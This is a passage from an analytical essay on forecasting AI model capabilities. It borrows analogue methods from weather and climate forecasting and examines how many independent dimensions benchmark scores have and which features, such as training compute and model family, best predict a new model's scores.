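A forecaster can learn more from a few cases than their number suggests. In *"Degrees of Freedom" and the Case Study* (1975), the psychologist Donald Campbell revised his earlier view that studies of a single case are almost worthless to science because they offer no comparison. He argued that an explanation of one case usually has many other implications for the same case, and that a careful researcher gives up the explanation if most of them turn out to be false. Checking each implication tests the explanation, much as a new case would.

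Suppose a forecaster believes that a predecessor improved because its developer trained it on problems with checkable answers. If that explanation is right, the predecessor should have improved a great deal in mathematics and programming but little in recalling facts. Its scores should have risen steadily during that training, and a model built from the same base without it should have improved much less. If each of these four results had an even chance of occurring even if the explanation were wrong, and they were independent, all four would occur by luck only one time in 16. If they amounted to only two independent results, the chance would be one in four.

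Such checks support an explanation of what happened in the predecessor, but the forecaster still has only one case from which to estimate how often the same cause has the same effect in other models. The checks are more useful for choosing which features to match. If they show that the type of training caused the gain, the forecaster can drop several other features and search more of the record for matches.

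### How to manage with a short record

The most direct way to find more analogues is to match fewer features. In 1989 van den Dool found no good large-scale match for a weather map in 30 years of data, but usually found several for a region with a radius of about 900 kilometers. Forecasts from those regional matches did better than assuming the weather would stay the same. Another way to match fewer features is to ignore detail. *“Waves” vs. “particles” in the atmosphere's phase space* (Ghil and Robertson, 2002) reports that the details of a weather pattern are lost after about 10 days, but certain broad features recur after 10 to 50 days.

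Cecconi and colleagues found the same benefit from ignoring detail in a second simulation, which linked each of five slow variables to ten small, fast ones. The system had about ten dimensions at a strict tolerance but only about three at a looser one, where the fast variables hardly affected the distance between states. A mediocre match on the whole system was still good enough to predict the slow variables.

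Tides are a practical example. The sea has turbulence at many scales, so a full description of it would need very many dimensions, but water levels behave as if they had only three or four. People could already compile useful tide tables from past records in the first half of the nineteenth century.

A forecaster of AI models can similarly predict a general index instead of a score on every benchmark, provided the scores really do reduce to a few numbers. This forecast is coarser, since someone can predict a model's ECI well without knowing whether the model will be unusually strong in cybersecurity.

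Another remedy is to build an analogue out of several past cases. The NOAA Climate Prediction Center's *CPC Constructed Analogue (CA) Statistical Model* describes a seasonal forecasting method that uses a weighted sum of past patterns to match current conditions as closely as desired. The method compares five main patterns of global sea surface temperature in each of four consecutive three-month periods. Van den Dool's 1994 paper found that constructed analogues clearly outperformed natural ones on at least one task, inferring surface weather in the United States from air pressure patterns higher up.

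In an invented AI example, a developer plans to upgrade a model that scores 50, using 8 times the compute. The record contains two upgrades. Upgrade A started at 40, used 4 times the compute and gained 14 points. Upgrade B started at 60, used 16 times the compute and gained 8. Neither is close to the target, but an equal mixture of the two matches it on both features, because 50 is halfway between 40 and 60, and 8 is halfway between 4 and 16 when counted in doublings. Averaging the two gains gives a forecast of 11 points. This method works only if the features' effects on the gain are roughly linear and additive.

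Local regression, which fits a line to the cases near the target, relies on a similar assumption. The line corrects for much of the mismatch, so the forecaster can use cases from farther away. If the true relation curves smoothly, the squared error falls in proportion to M^(−4/(4+D)). Halving it in ten dimensions takes 11 times as many cases, instead of 64 times as many. But fitting the line means estimating 11 numbers, and a record of 30 cases hardly contains enough nearby cases for that.

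Forecasters can also average the outcomes of several loose matches, but this helps less than they might hope. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case*, an article on the US government site climate.gov, describes six analogues selected for forecasting El Niño and La Niña, the irregular warming and cooling of the tropical Pacific. The six went on to develop very differently, and according to the article, a more sophisticated selection would probably reduce the spread only slightly. The main problem is that the record contains no cases close enough, though the selection criteria also leave out some relevant information.

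Averaging removes only the errors that differ from one analogue to the next. If each analogue's error has variance v, and any two errors have correlation r, the average of n of them has an error variance of

v × (r + (1 − r)/n).

For six independent analogues this is 0.17v. If r is 0.5, it is 0.58v, and even a thousand analogues can't bring it below 0.5v. Similarities among AI models from the same few years, such as in hardware and training methods, could make their errors correlated. Disagreement among analogues can still be useful. Van den Dool found that the spread of his regional analogue forecasts was a very good guide to their accuracy.

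### Waiting for a match or fitting a rule

*Contraction versus Recurrence* (Popovich, preprint, July 2026) presents a theorem comparing what it takes to search for matches with what it takes to fit a rule. The theorem concerns a system that follows fixed laws, where we can measure only one quantity. One strategy, recurrence, is to wait until the system returns to within a tolerance e of an earlier state. The necessary record grows as e^(−D), as before.

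The alternative is contraction. A computer keeps a running estimate of the system's full state, uses it to predict the next measurement, and corrects the estimate according to how far off the prediction was. If every correction shrinks the remaining error by a fixed factor, the number of steps needed to reach an error of e grows only with the logarithm of 1/e. If each correction halves the error, for example, 10 steps reduce it about a thousandfold and 20 steps about a millionfold.

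Popovich tested both strategies on a well-known set of three equations by Lorenz, whose states have an effective dimension of about 2. With tolerance measured relative to the signal's normal variation, the average wait for a match was 222 steps at a tolerance of 0.2, 607 at 0.1 and 1,636 at 0.05. By extrapolation, waiting for a match within one millionth would take 2 trillion steps, while the correcting procedure reached that tolerance in 107 steps.

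This gap is less certain than it looks. The three measured waits grow 2.7-fold with each halving of the tolerance, while a dimension of 2.05 predicts 4.1-fold growth. If the slower growth continued, the wait would be about 10 billion steps. Popovich also acknowledges that the tolerance means different things for the two strategies. For recurrence it is the distance between two states, and for contraction it is the error in the strength of the correction. Either way, contraction takes far fewer steps, but its guarantee holds only where a linear rule describes the system, at least locally. The guarantee also applies to estimates of the present state, and chaos still limits forecasts as much as before.

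AI progress may not meet these conditions, since no one has shown that it follows fixed laws of this kind. To decide which data qualify, Popovich proposes testing whether past patterns predict a series better than they predict a scrambled version of it. A record of about 10,000 laser measurements passed this test, but a record of 3,330 monthly sunspot counts failed, even though a simple calculation gave it an apparently low dimension of 2.26.

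Short records easily produce low dimension estimates. Popovich cites a rule by Eckmann and Ruelle that a dimension estimated from the frequency of matches can't credibly exceed 2 log₁₀ N, where N is the number of data points. The limit is about 3 for 30 AI models and about 5 for 300. A forecaster who counted close matches among 30 models and found three dimensions would learn very little, because the method could hardly have found more.

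### What changes when the target lies beyond the record?

The matching formula assumes that the target comes from the same population as the past cases. Weather roughly satisfies this assumption because temperatures and pressures stay within limits, and given enough time the atmosphere would return close to almost any earlier state. A frontier model does not satisfy it. Suppose the model uses ten times the compute of any previous model, and the forecaster accepts a difference of up to a factor of three. Then no past case matches on compute, so p is zero for this feature. The expected number of full matches is therefore zero for every M, and adding more old models to the record won't help.

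A target case can fall outside the range of past cases even when there is no upward trend. If a new case comes from the same population as 30 old ones, its value on any one continuous feature has a 2 in 31 chance of being the highest or lowest. The chance that it falls outside the earlier range on at least one feature is 18% with three independent features and 49% with ten. A forecaster who matches models on ten such features would therefore be extrapolating about half the time, and the steady growth of AI systems raises that share.

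Climate scientists have the same difficulty with global warming. They have used unusually warm past years as analogues for a warmer future, but *More about analogues and GCMs* points out that the short climate record may contain nothing like the long-term warming to come. According to the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, researchers usually build scenarios from these analogues by calculating how a region's climate in a warm period differed from its long-term average or from a cold period. They use that difference instead of the absolute temperature.

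AI forecasters can likewise describe a model by how it differs from its predecessor or from the best model of its time. The target may use more compute than any earlier model, but if it uses ten times as much as its predecessor, several earlier models may have made the same jump. Measured by its increase in compute, the target then lies within the record, and the matching formula applies again. This assumes that a tenfold increase has about the same effect at any scale. The falling return to compute between LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 is a reason to doubt that.

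Fitted rules can forecast cases outside the range of the record, but they multiply the errors in the data. Suppose a target starts at 80 and will use 64 times the compute. Counting upgrade B from the earlier example twice and subtracting upgrade A once matches the target exactly on both features, and predicts a gain of 2 × 8 − 14, or 2 points. If random influences give each past gain an independent error with variance v, this forecast has an error variance of 4v + v, or 5v. That is ten times the 0.5v of the equal mixture, which stayed between the two past cases. Assuming that the straight line continues can add further error.

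It is safer to predict the new level from a trend and use the analogues only to correct that prediction. Weather forecasters have long corrected their computer models in a similar way. They find past situations in which the model made a similar forecast, then adjust today's forecast by the model's errors in those cases (Hamill 2006). For an AI model, the forecaster would extend the trend to the release date, find past models that resembled the target in relative terms, and calculate how far each ended up above or below the trend of its time.

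Suppose the trend predicts an ECI of 160 for the target, and three similar past models came in 5, 1 and 3 points above their trends. The average is 3 points, so the corrected forecast is 163. With only three analogues, part of that average is probably luck. A standard adjustment multiplies it by

n / (n + s/t),

where n is the number of analogues, s is the variance among similar models and t is the variance between the true averages of different kinds of model. If s is three times t, three analogues justify half the correction, and the forecast is 161.5. With 30 analogues, the forecaster could apply 91% of it.

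Hamill says the method requires a relatively stable climate. For AI, it requires a stable trend, and the recent acceleration that METR found in Anthropic's models suggests that the trend can break. If it does, deviations from the old trend may be a poor guide to deviations from the new one. The forecaster then has to fit a new trend to the models released since the break, which may shrink a record of 30 cases to four or five.

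## How many independent dimensions do AI capabilities have?

Suppose a forecaster describes every past model by its scores on ten benchmarks and looks for one that matches the target's predecessor on all ten. If the scores were independent and a random model had a one in ten chance of matching on each, then by the matching formula from the last section, the forecaster would need ten billion past models to expect one match. But if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, a model that matches on average score is likely to match on the individual benchmarks too, and a small number of past models may be enough.

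Psychologists have asked the same question about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single quantity typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's test scores. For AI models, estimates range from 39% to over 90%, and much of the disagreement arises because studies use different models and tests.

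### Components, factors and chance

The usual tool is principal component analysis. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and has four steps:

1. Rescale each column so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. Ten benchmarks then have a total variance of 10.
2. Compute the correlation between every pair of benchmarks.
3. Find the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, using weights whose squares add up to 1. This sum is the first component, and its variance is the first eigenvalue.
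4. Among the weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the first component, find the one that varies most. Continue until there are as many components as benchmarks.

For two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2. The first component is essentially the average of the two scores and accounts for 90% of the variance. The second is the difference between the two scores.

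The effective number of dimensions is

(sum of eigenvalues)² / (sum of squared eigenvalues).

This gives the same result as the formula in the last section, because the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared correlations. Suppose that, for ten benchmarks, the first component accounts for 75% of the variance and the other nine share the rest evenly. The first eigenvalue is then 7.5 and the others are about 0.28 each. Their squares add up to about 56.9, so the effective number is 100/56.9, or about 1.8.

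This number also reflects random error and the peculiarities of single benchmarks, since both contribute variance. Factor analysis is meant to separate these out by treating each score as the sum of a part that depends on a few shared factors and a part specific to that benchmark. A benchmark's loading measures how strongly it depends on a factor. With one factor, the analyst looks for loadings whose products reproduce the correlations between benchmarks, so two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, prefer this method because one odd benchmark with a lot of variance can dominate a principal component.

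Neither method settles how many components or factors to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which means the component accounts for more variance than a single benchmark. With few models, this rule keeps too many components, because even unrelated benchmarks will show some correlation by chance. Parallel analysis estimates the effect of chance by shuffling each benchmark's scores separately, which destroys any real relation between the benchmarks, and recomputing the eigenvalues. After thousands of repetitions, it keeps a component only if its real eigenvalue is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones. In one of Krakauer's datasets, with nine models and six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49, which passed Kaiser's rule but fell short of the 1.92 that parallel analysis required.

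### Most benchmarks rank models in a similar order

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which measure how similarly two benchmarks rank models. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A coding score is therefore almost as good a guide to a mathematics score as to another coding score, though it predicts neither precisely. If we treat these figures as ordinary correlations r, knowing one score reduces the typical error in predicting the other by 1 − √(1 − r²), which is 39% within a category and 27% across categories.

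Ho and colleagues used a single number to represent each AI model's general capability. Fitted to 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks, their statistical model accounted for an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. They say that a single number can't really capture a model's capabilities and that they chose it for simplicity.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) provides the clearest case of a single dimension. In the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, parallel analysis supported one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. This is close to the worked example above, which had 1.8 effective dimensions. The true figure for these ten benchmarks is probably slightly lower, because a first principal component always accounts for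 at least as much variance as a single factor.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a less dominant first component. The component had positive weights on all the benchmarks but explained only about half of the variance, so the effective number of dimensions could be almost 4. The analysis used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated each missing score from the five most similar models.

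The second component was borderline in a statistical test against chance. Models scored high on it if they were good at office tasks and operating a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the analyst immediately recognised this pattern as Claude's. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, including GPT-5. Chance would be unlikely to sort the models so neatly by developer, so the component may be real despite the borderline test result.

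Claudiness matters for forecasting because it is evidence about why the general factor exists. Epoch AI contrasts two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for progress on each. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Anthropic's focus on coding did not bring exceptional results in advanced mathematics, which is weak evidence for the contingent explanation. If that explanation is right, the correlations in past data depend partly on developers' priorities and could weaken when those priorities change.

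### Does a second dimension improve predictions?

A second component can be real but not useful. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 models with public weights, from 23 families, text versions of 13 psychological tests, such as repeating a list of digits backward and naming a color while ignoring a conflicting word. Parallel analysis kept two components. The first explained 39% of the variance and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. The second was only slightly larger than chance would produce, and the corresponding factor changed a good deal when the researchers resampled the families.

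They then left out one family at a time. Using the remaining families, they built the first component from 12 of the tests and fitted its relation to the 13th. They used that relation to predict the left-out family's scores on the 13th test, then repeated this with the second component added. The second component reduced the prediction error by 3.2%, but the uncertainty interval ran from a 1.5% increase to a 15.7% reduction. Sorting the tests into psychologists' categories, such as working memory and social reasoning, helped about as little. About 15% of all possible groupings of the same sizes did at least as well.

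The result gives forecasters little reason to match unfamiliar models on a second dimension, but it doesn't rule out a useful one. Hou and colleagues also simulated scores in which the categories were as real as they appear to be in people. The gain in prediction was clearly above zero in only 26 of 100 simulations, so the test would often miss an effect of that size.

CogBattery also shows why the effective number of dimensions can be larger than the number of components an analyst keeps. Its first component explains 39% of the variance and its second eigenvalue is 2.22, so the effective number could be as high as 5. Most of the difference comes from small components that parallel analysis can't distinguish from chance. A forecaster can't usefully match models on these components, but they still add to the error when forecasting a single test.

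### Do release dates create the general factor?

The main objection to all these figures is that they pool models of very different ages. GPT-2 is worse than GPT-5 at practically everything, so a dataset that includes both will show high correlations even between unrelated skills. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own correlations, since the models with METR time horizons date from 2019 to 2025.

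Krakauer measured the effect using scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025, of which 19 had results on all five of his core benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). Release date alone accounted for 47% of the variance in GSM8K scores and 72% in GPQA Diamond scores. The two benchmarks would therefore have a correlation of √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58, even if time were the only thing connecting them.

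He then fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model lay above or below it. All ten correlations between the five benchmarks remained positive, although their average fell from 0.82 to 0.71. The weakest was 0.47, between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. By this calculation, time accounts for about three quarters of that pair's original correlation of roughly 0.76.

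| Models, five benchmarks | Number of models | Share of the first component | Effective number of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All periods | 19 | 90% | 1.23 |
| All periods, time trend removed | 19 | 77% | 1.61 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% | 1.19 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% | 1.62 |

Krakauer also gives an effective number of 1.9 for all the models together, but the eigenvalues he reports yield the 1.23 in the table. Either way, a strong general factor remains after removing the time trend, which means that models that are better than expected for their date at one thing tend to be better than expected at the others.

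The last two rows are his evidence that the general factor rose and then fell. He argues that in 2023 developers were all training larger models on more data, so all abilities rose together, and that they later began to specialise, for example through extra training on code, long chains of reasoning, and tools. On four benchmarks, the first component's share fell further after September 2024, to 64%, but only four models had the necessary scores.

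The decline is plausible but poorly established. Each period has only seven models. The time trend probably inflated the earlier period's 92%, because that period lasted 13 months and MATH scores in the dataset rose by about 34 points a year. Krakauer says the trend can't explain the fall from 92% to 77% because it is negligible within six months, but the earlier period was more than twice that long. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach the top of a benchmark, the real differences between them shrink and random error has more influence on their order, which lowers correlations even if no developer specialises.

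Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is that most correlations turn negative once he removes the first component. He takes this to mean that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. What remains for each model must add up to about zero, so a model above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on another. With five benchmarks, this alone makes the average correlation about −1/4, close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

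He found no second component that passed parallel analysis, but in most of his datasets none could have. For the 19 models and five benchmarks, the first eigenvalue was 4.50, which left only 0.50 for the other four components together, and the second needed 1.48 to pass. His results are good evidence for a general factor but provide almost no evidence about whether there is another dimension.

Model size has a similar effect to release date. When Hou and colleagues removed the influence of size, the first component's share fell from 39% to 27%. A forecaster who has matched models on release date and training compute has therefore accounted for much of the general factor. The remaining differences are spread across more dimensions than the figures for the whole record suggest.

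### Why do some studies find more dimensions?

Maimon and colleagues found eight factors, including long-document comprehension, specialised knowledge and graduate-level reasoning, in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They used a broader set of tasks than the other studies, including summarisation, dialogue and ethical judgement. They also counted factors more generously, using Kaiser's rule and keeping enough factors to cover 85% of the variance. Some of these factors are weak. For example, no task has a loading above 0.38 on the social and ethical judgement factor, so that factor accounts for at most 14% of the variance in any task.

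The eight factors were stable when the researchers removed 30% of the models, but stable factors don't necessarily improve a forecast of overall quality. For 13 models, the average of the eight factor scores had a correlation of 0.73 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, while a plain average of all the task scores had a correlation of 0.86. Maimon and colleagues reply that a narrow group of tasks produces much of the 0.86 correlation, which is a fair reason to prefer the factors for describing a model's strengths.

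In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures of AI capabilities, using answers to individual questions from over 4,000 models on a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. They tested each structure on answers left out of the fitting, measuring how often it gave a correct answer a higher predicted chance of being correct than a wrong one. The structure with one general factor did this 90% of the time. Adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised the rate to 95% and gave the smallest average error of the six.

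An even more flexible structure, which allowed the separate factors to be correlated, fitted the known data best but scored only 77% on the left-out answers. Extra dimensions can therefore make forecasts worse, even with data from thousands of models. Many of the 4,000 models are also variants of a small number of base models, so the effective sample is smaller than 4,000.

The ADeLe Team criticises finding dimensions in past scores, because factor analysis detects only abilities on which the models differ. If every model of a generation has an ability, or none has it, the ability adds no variance and produces no factor. Suppose no model in the record can operate a web browser. All of them score zero on browser tasks, so the analysis finds no such dimension. When a new model learns to use a browser, the number of dimensions goes up, and the earlier correlations could not have predicted this.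 A dimension count from past models is therefore a poor guide to abilities that only future models will have.

The team instead defines the dimensions in advance, using 18 scales, such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences, to rate how much of each ability a task demands. A model's results then show the highest level of each demand it can meet. For GPT-4o, predictions based on these levels ranked a task it solved above one it failed 88% of the time for familiar kinds of task and 85% for new ones. Across all 15 models in the study, the figure for new kinds of task ranged from 73% to 85%.

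These results support using detailed task descriptions, but they don't establish that AI models have 18 independent abilities. Fifteen models can differ in at most 14 independent ways, so the dataset could not have shown 18. Scales with different definitions may also rise together, as benchmark scores do.

Comparing models with people gives another reason to use several dimensions. Most people do very well on simple abstract puzzles and hardly better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. A single score can't show that people are better at the puzzles and these models are better at the science questions. A version of the ECI with four axes separates abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. But only 6% of the entries in its table of scores are filled, and repeated runs produced different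 axes until the researchers added assumptions, such as that a new model usually improves on its predecessor. More dimensions can describe the differences better, but there are often too few scores to determine what those dimensions are.

### What a forecaster can do with one or two dimensions

A strong general factor makes averages much easier to forecast than single scores. Suppose that every pair of benchmarks has a correlation r of 0.7. One benchmark then predicts another with an error about 29% smaller than a guess at the mean. But the correlation between the average of n benchmarks and the average of n others is

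nr / (1 + (n − 1)r),

which is 0.96 for n = 10. The error is then 72% smaller. What is peculiar to each benchmark mostly cancels in the average, and the general factor remains.

This makes a short record more useful. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict a broad index from a record of 30 past models. If one in ten has a similar enough general score, the forecaster has three analogues. Also requiring a rough match on a second dimension, such as whether the developer favors practical tasks over mathematics, might keep one in three of those, leaving a single case. A forecaster with 30 models can therefore match on about two dimensions, which is roughly as many as the scores support. For a broad index, matching on the second dimension is probably not worth losing two analogues, since the average already cancels most of that dimension's effect.

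A single benchmark is harder to forecast. In the data of Haznitrama and colleagues, a benchmark with a loading of 0.76 on the general factor shares about 58% of its variance with that factor. The other 42% reflects random error and abilities peculiar to that benchmark. A closer match on the general score won't reduce the forecast error that comes from this 42%.

The general factor may not predict a skill at all if the benchmarks leave that skill out. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models visual pattern puzzles from a classic intelligence test. The scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.7, but the result gives no support for forecasting this skill from the average. Six of the models also had scores on ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract visual puzzles, and for those six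 the correlation between the two tests was 0.87. A forecaster interested in such a skill would do better to look for analogues that match on a closely related test, even if their general scores differ.

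## Which features of earlier models best predict a new model's scores?

One way to find out is to hide some models' scores, predict them from the other models, and measure how much the error falls with each added feature. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, using a dataset of 285 models with public weights, from 170 families, and 12 benchmarks ranging from everyday common sense to graduate-level science. The errors below are average distances between predicted and actual scores, on a scale of 0 to 100.

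| Features used | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Training compute | 14.2 |
| Model size and amount of training data | 11.0 |
| Training compute and model family | 4.8 |
| Model size, amount of training data and model family | 6.1 |
| The same three features, linked to scores through a few shared skills | 5.9 to 11.7 |

Adding model family to forecasts based on training compute cut their error by two thirds. Replacing compute with model size and data cut it by less than a quarter, and didn't help forecasts that already used the family. The difference between 4.8 and 6.1 could be due to chance, since their standard errors are 0.5 and 0.7.

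Cai and colleagues name only ten test models, from six model families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2. They also don't report a forecast that uses no features, such as each benchmark's average score, so the table shows which features reduce the error but not whether compute alone is informative. Compute alone may not be informative on every benchmark. On GPQA, the forecast from compute alone was off by 22.7 points. Open models' scores there were mostly not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so their average would probably have been a better forecast.

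### Compute, model size and training data

Forecasters started with compute because scaling laws link it to a model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word of a text. A common form is

L ≈ E + A/s^α + B/t^β,

where L is the loss, s is the number of parameters in the model (its adjustable weights), t is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) it was trained on, and the other letters are constants. A larger model or more data brings the loss closer to its minimum, E. For most language models, the training compute is about 6st arithmetic operations.

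Getting from compute to a benchmark score takes a second curve, which starts at the score expected from guessing and levels off at 100%. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, uses

score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a(log n − d)),

where n is the size of the model, g the guessing rate, d the difficulty of the test, a the steepness of the curve, and σ the same S-shaped function as in the ECI. The curve also works with compute in place of size.

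David Owen made an early test of compute-only forecasts in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). He used BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and predicted the scores of models with ten times the compute of the models he had used to fit his forecasts. His average error was 6 points for the overall score and 18 points for individual tasks. This fits the earlier finding that average scores are easier to forecast than the individual scores behind them.

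Kearns fitted the curve to 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from the same collection, using size as the only feature. Size accounted for 52% of the variance in scores on a task about humorous changes to names, but 12% on a logic puzzle about who is lying. These figures measure how well the curve fits known scores, so forecasts for new models would usually be less accurate.

One weakness of compute as a feature is that very different models can use the same amount. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens uses as much compute as one with 7 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion. In Cai and colleagues' equations, mathematical skill has a coefficient of 0.77 on training data and 0.43 on size, while common sense has 0.38 on data and 0.84 on size. At equal compute, the small model with more data should therefore be better at mathematics and the large one better at common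 sense.

But knowing both quantities didn't reliably improve the forecasts. All of the improvement over compute-based forecasts came from three of the 12 benchmarks: GPQA, BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories. On the other nine, the average error rose slightly, from 8.9 to 9.7 points. On the school arithmetic test GSM8K, it rose from 11.3 to 17.4. A feature that affects scores can still make forecasts worse, because the forecaster has to estimate its effect from limited data.

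### Why the model family helps so much

The most accurate forecast in the table gives every family its own starting level and assumes that compute has the same effect in all families. Leaving guessing aside, it can be written as

log-odds of a correct answer = a(f) + b log C,

where C is training compute, a(f) is the level of family f, and b is the common effect of compute. Suppose a family has one earlier model, which gets 60% of questions right, and ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2. The odds are 1.5 for the earlier model, so they should be 3.3 for a larger model with ten times the compute. That gives a forecast of 77%.

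This is the kind of analogue forecast that Platzer and colleagues studied. The earlier models must come from the same family as the new one, but they can differ from it in compute because the formula corrects for that difference.

The method also avoids much of the data loss that matching usually causes, because it uses the family's own models only to set the level and estimates the effect of compute from all families. One model is enough to set a family's level, but estimating the effect of compute from that family alone would take at least two, and the dataset has fewer than two models per family on average.

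A model's family is so useful because it reflects many other features that outsiders rarely know, such as the choice of training texts and the details of post-training. Results on IFEval, which tests how exactly a model follows instructions, provide some evidence for this. Developers usually teach this skill in post-training, which size and data don't describe. The error in predicting IFEval scores was 19.7 points using compute and 19.2 using size and data, but only 6.4 using compute and family.

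We can also use Cai and colleagues' coefficients to express differences between families as amounts of compute. If its size and data grew by the same factor, an average family's model with 1 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens would need about 5 times the compute to match a family one standard deviation better at mathematics. It would need about 16 times the compute to match a family one standard deviation better at following instructions.

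The forecast also depends on how narrowly the forecaster defines a family. Cai and colleagues count a fine-tuned version as a separate family from its base model, because the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict. When they compared the Yi-1.5 models with their chat versions, the chat versions were clearly better at following instructions but hardly different in other skills. A forecaster who put both in one family would get the level of instruction following wrong.

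### Had the forecasts already seen the target's family?

An error of 4.8 points is impressive for a model from an unknown family, but much less so for a larger version of a known model. Cai and colleagues write that they excluded the test models and their families from the fitting data. But a family's level can't be estimated without a score from it, so the forecasts that used the family must have drawn on some such information, and their description doesn't explain how.

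The 4.8-point error is most safely read as applying to a new model in a family whose level is already known. For the first model of a new family, the rows without the family are a better guide, with errors of 11 to 14 points.

In a separate test, Cai and colleagues kept smaller versions of each target model in the data. To predict Llama 3 70B, for example, they removed all Llama 3 models of that size but kept the smaller ones. They predicted ranges meant to contain the actual score 95% of the time, and nearly all the ranges did contain it. Most of the ranges were narrow, but those for GPQA and MuSR were wide.

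Most of the remaining uncertainty came from variation among models that the features didn't explain, and only a little came from errors in estimating the coefficients. Adding more models of the same kind would therefore hardly narrow the ranges. A forecaster would need new features that explain some of the remaining variation.

### Do shared skills improve the forecast?

Because benchmark scores are strongly correlated, a forecaster can first predict a few underlying skills and then derive all the scores from them. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed an early version in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). It has three steps:

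1. Reduce a table of benchmark scores to a few principal components for each model.
2. For each family, fit a line that relates these components to the logarithm of training compute.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that relates the components to the score on the benchmark of interest.

The method lets model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. But fitting a separate slope for each family requires estimating many more numbers, which Cai and colleagues argue leads to a poor fit and weak predictions.

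A later method called Sloth, by Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues, gives each family its own level but shares the slopes. The method of Cai and colleagues is similar:

skills = family level + β × (log s, log t, log s × log t)

score = g + (1 − g) × σ(λ × skills + h).

β contains the effects of size and data on each skill, λ measures how much a benchmark depends on each skill, and h measures how easy the benchmark is. Cai and colleagues also treat the family levels as draws from a bell curve, which keeps a family with only one or two models from getting an extreme level by chance.

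None of these methods beat the simple forecast from family and compute. The best version of Sloth had an error of 5.9 points, and the best version of Cai and colleagues' method had an error of 7.1 points. Adding skills didn't always improve their method, since adding a fifth skill raised its error to 8.8 points. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the simple forecast is more accurate overall, but they argue that their method is easier to interpret because its skills correspond to recognisable abilities.

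The skills sometimes helped a lot on individual benchmarks. On difficult mathematics problems, the method with four skills had an error of 3.4 points, compared with 8.2 for the forecast from family and compute. But some large improvements will be due to luck, because there were so many methods, 12 benchmarks and only about ten test models.

### How much do the new model's other scores help?

Once someone has tested the new model on a few tasks, a forecaster can use the results to predict its scores on other tasks. To measure how much this helps, Kearns left out each of the 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks in turn and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. For the task left out, he fitted the relation between abilities and scores using the weakest 80% of results, then used it to predict the strongest 20%.

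He compared size alone with two ways of estimating abilities. The first used principal components, following Ruan and colleagues. The second, his own, let size influence the abilities and allowed for random error in each task. The figures are mean squared errors on a stretched scale, so they are meaningful only relative to each other.

| Method | Error on the weakest 80% | Error on the strongest 20% |
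|---|---|---|
| Size alone | 1.70 | 3.56 |
| Principal components | 0.91 | 1.47 |
| Kearns's method | 0.86 | 1.16 |

Knowing the other tasks' scores reduced the squared error on the strongest results by 59% with principal components and 67% with Kearns's method. The improvement over size alone is large, but the difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and about 70% of that difference comes from a single task about ordering events in time.

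This test is harder than ordinary forecasting in one way. Kearns chose the strongest 20% of models by their scores on the missing task, so the group includes many that did unusually well on it for their general ability, and any method will tend to predict too low a score for them. The test is much easier in another way, because 18 of the 19 task scores are already known and all the tasks come from the same benchmark and testing procedure. The result is evidence about filling gaps in a new model's results, but it doesn't apply to forecasts made before anyone has tested the model.

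### Choosing features that don't repeat each other

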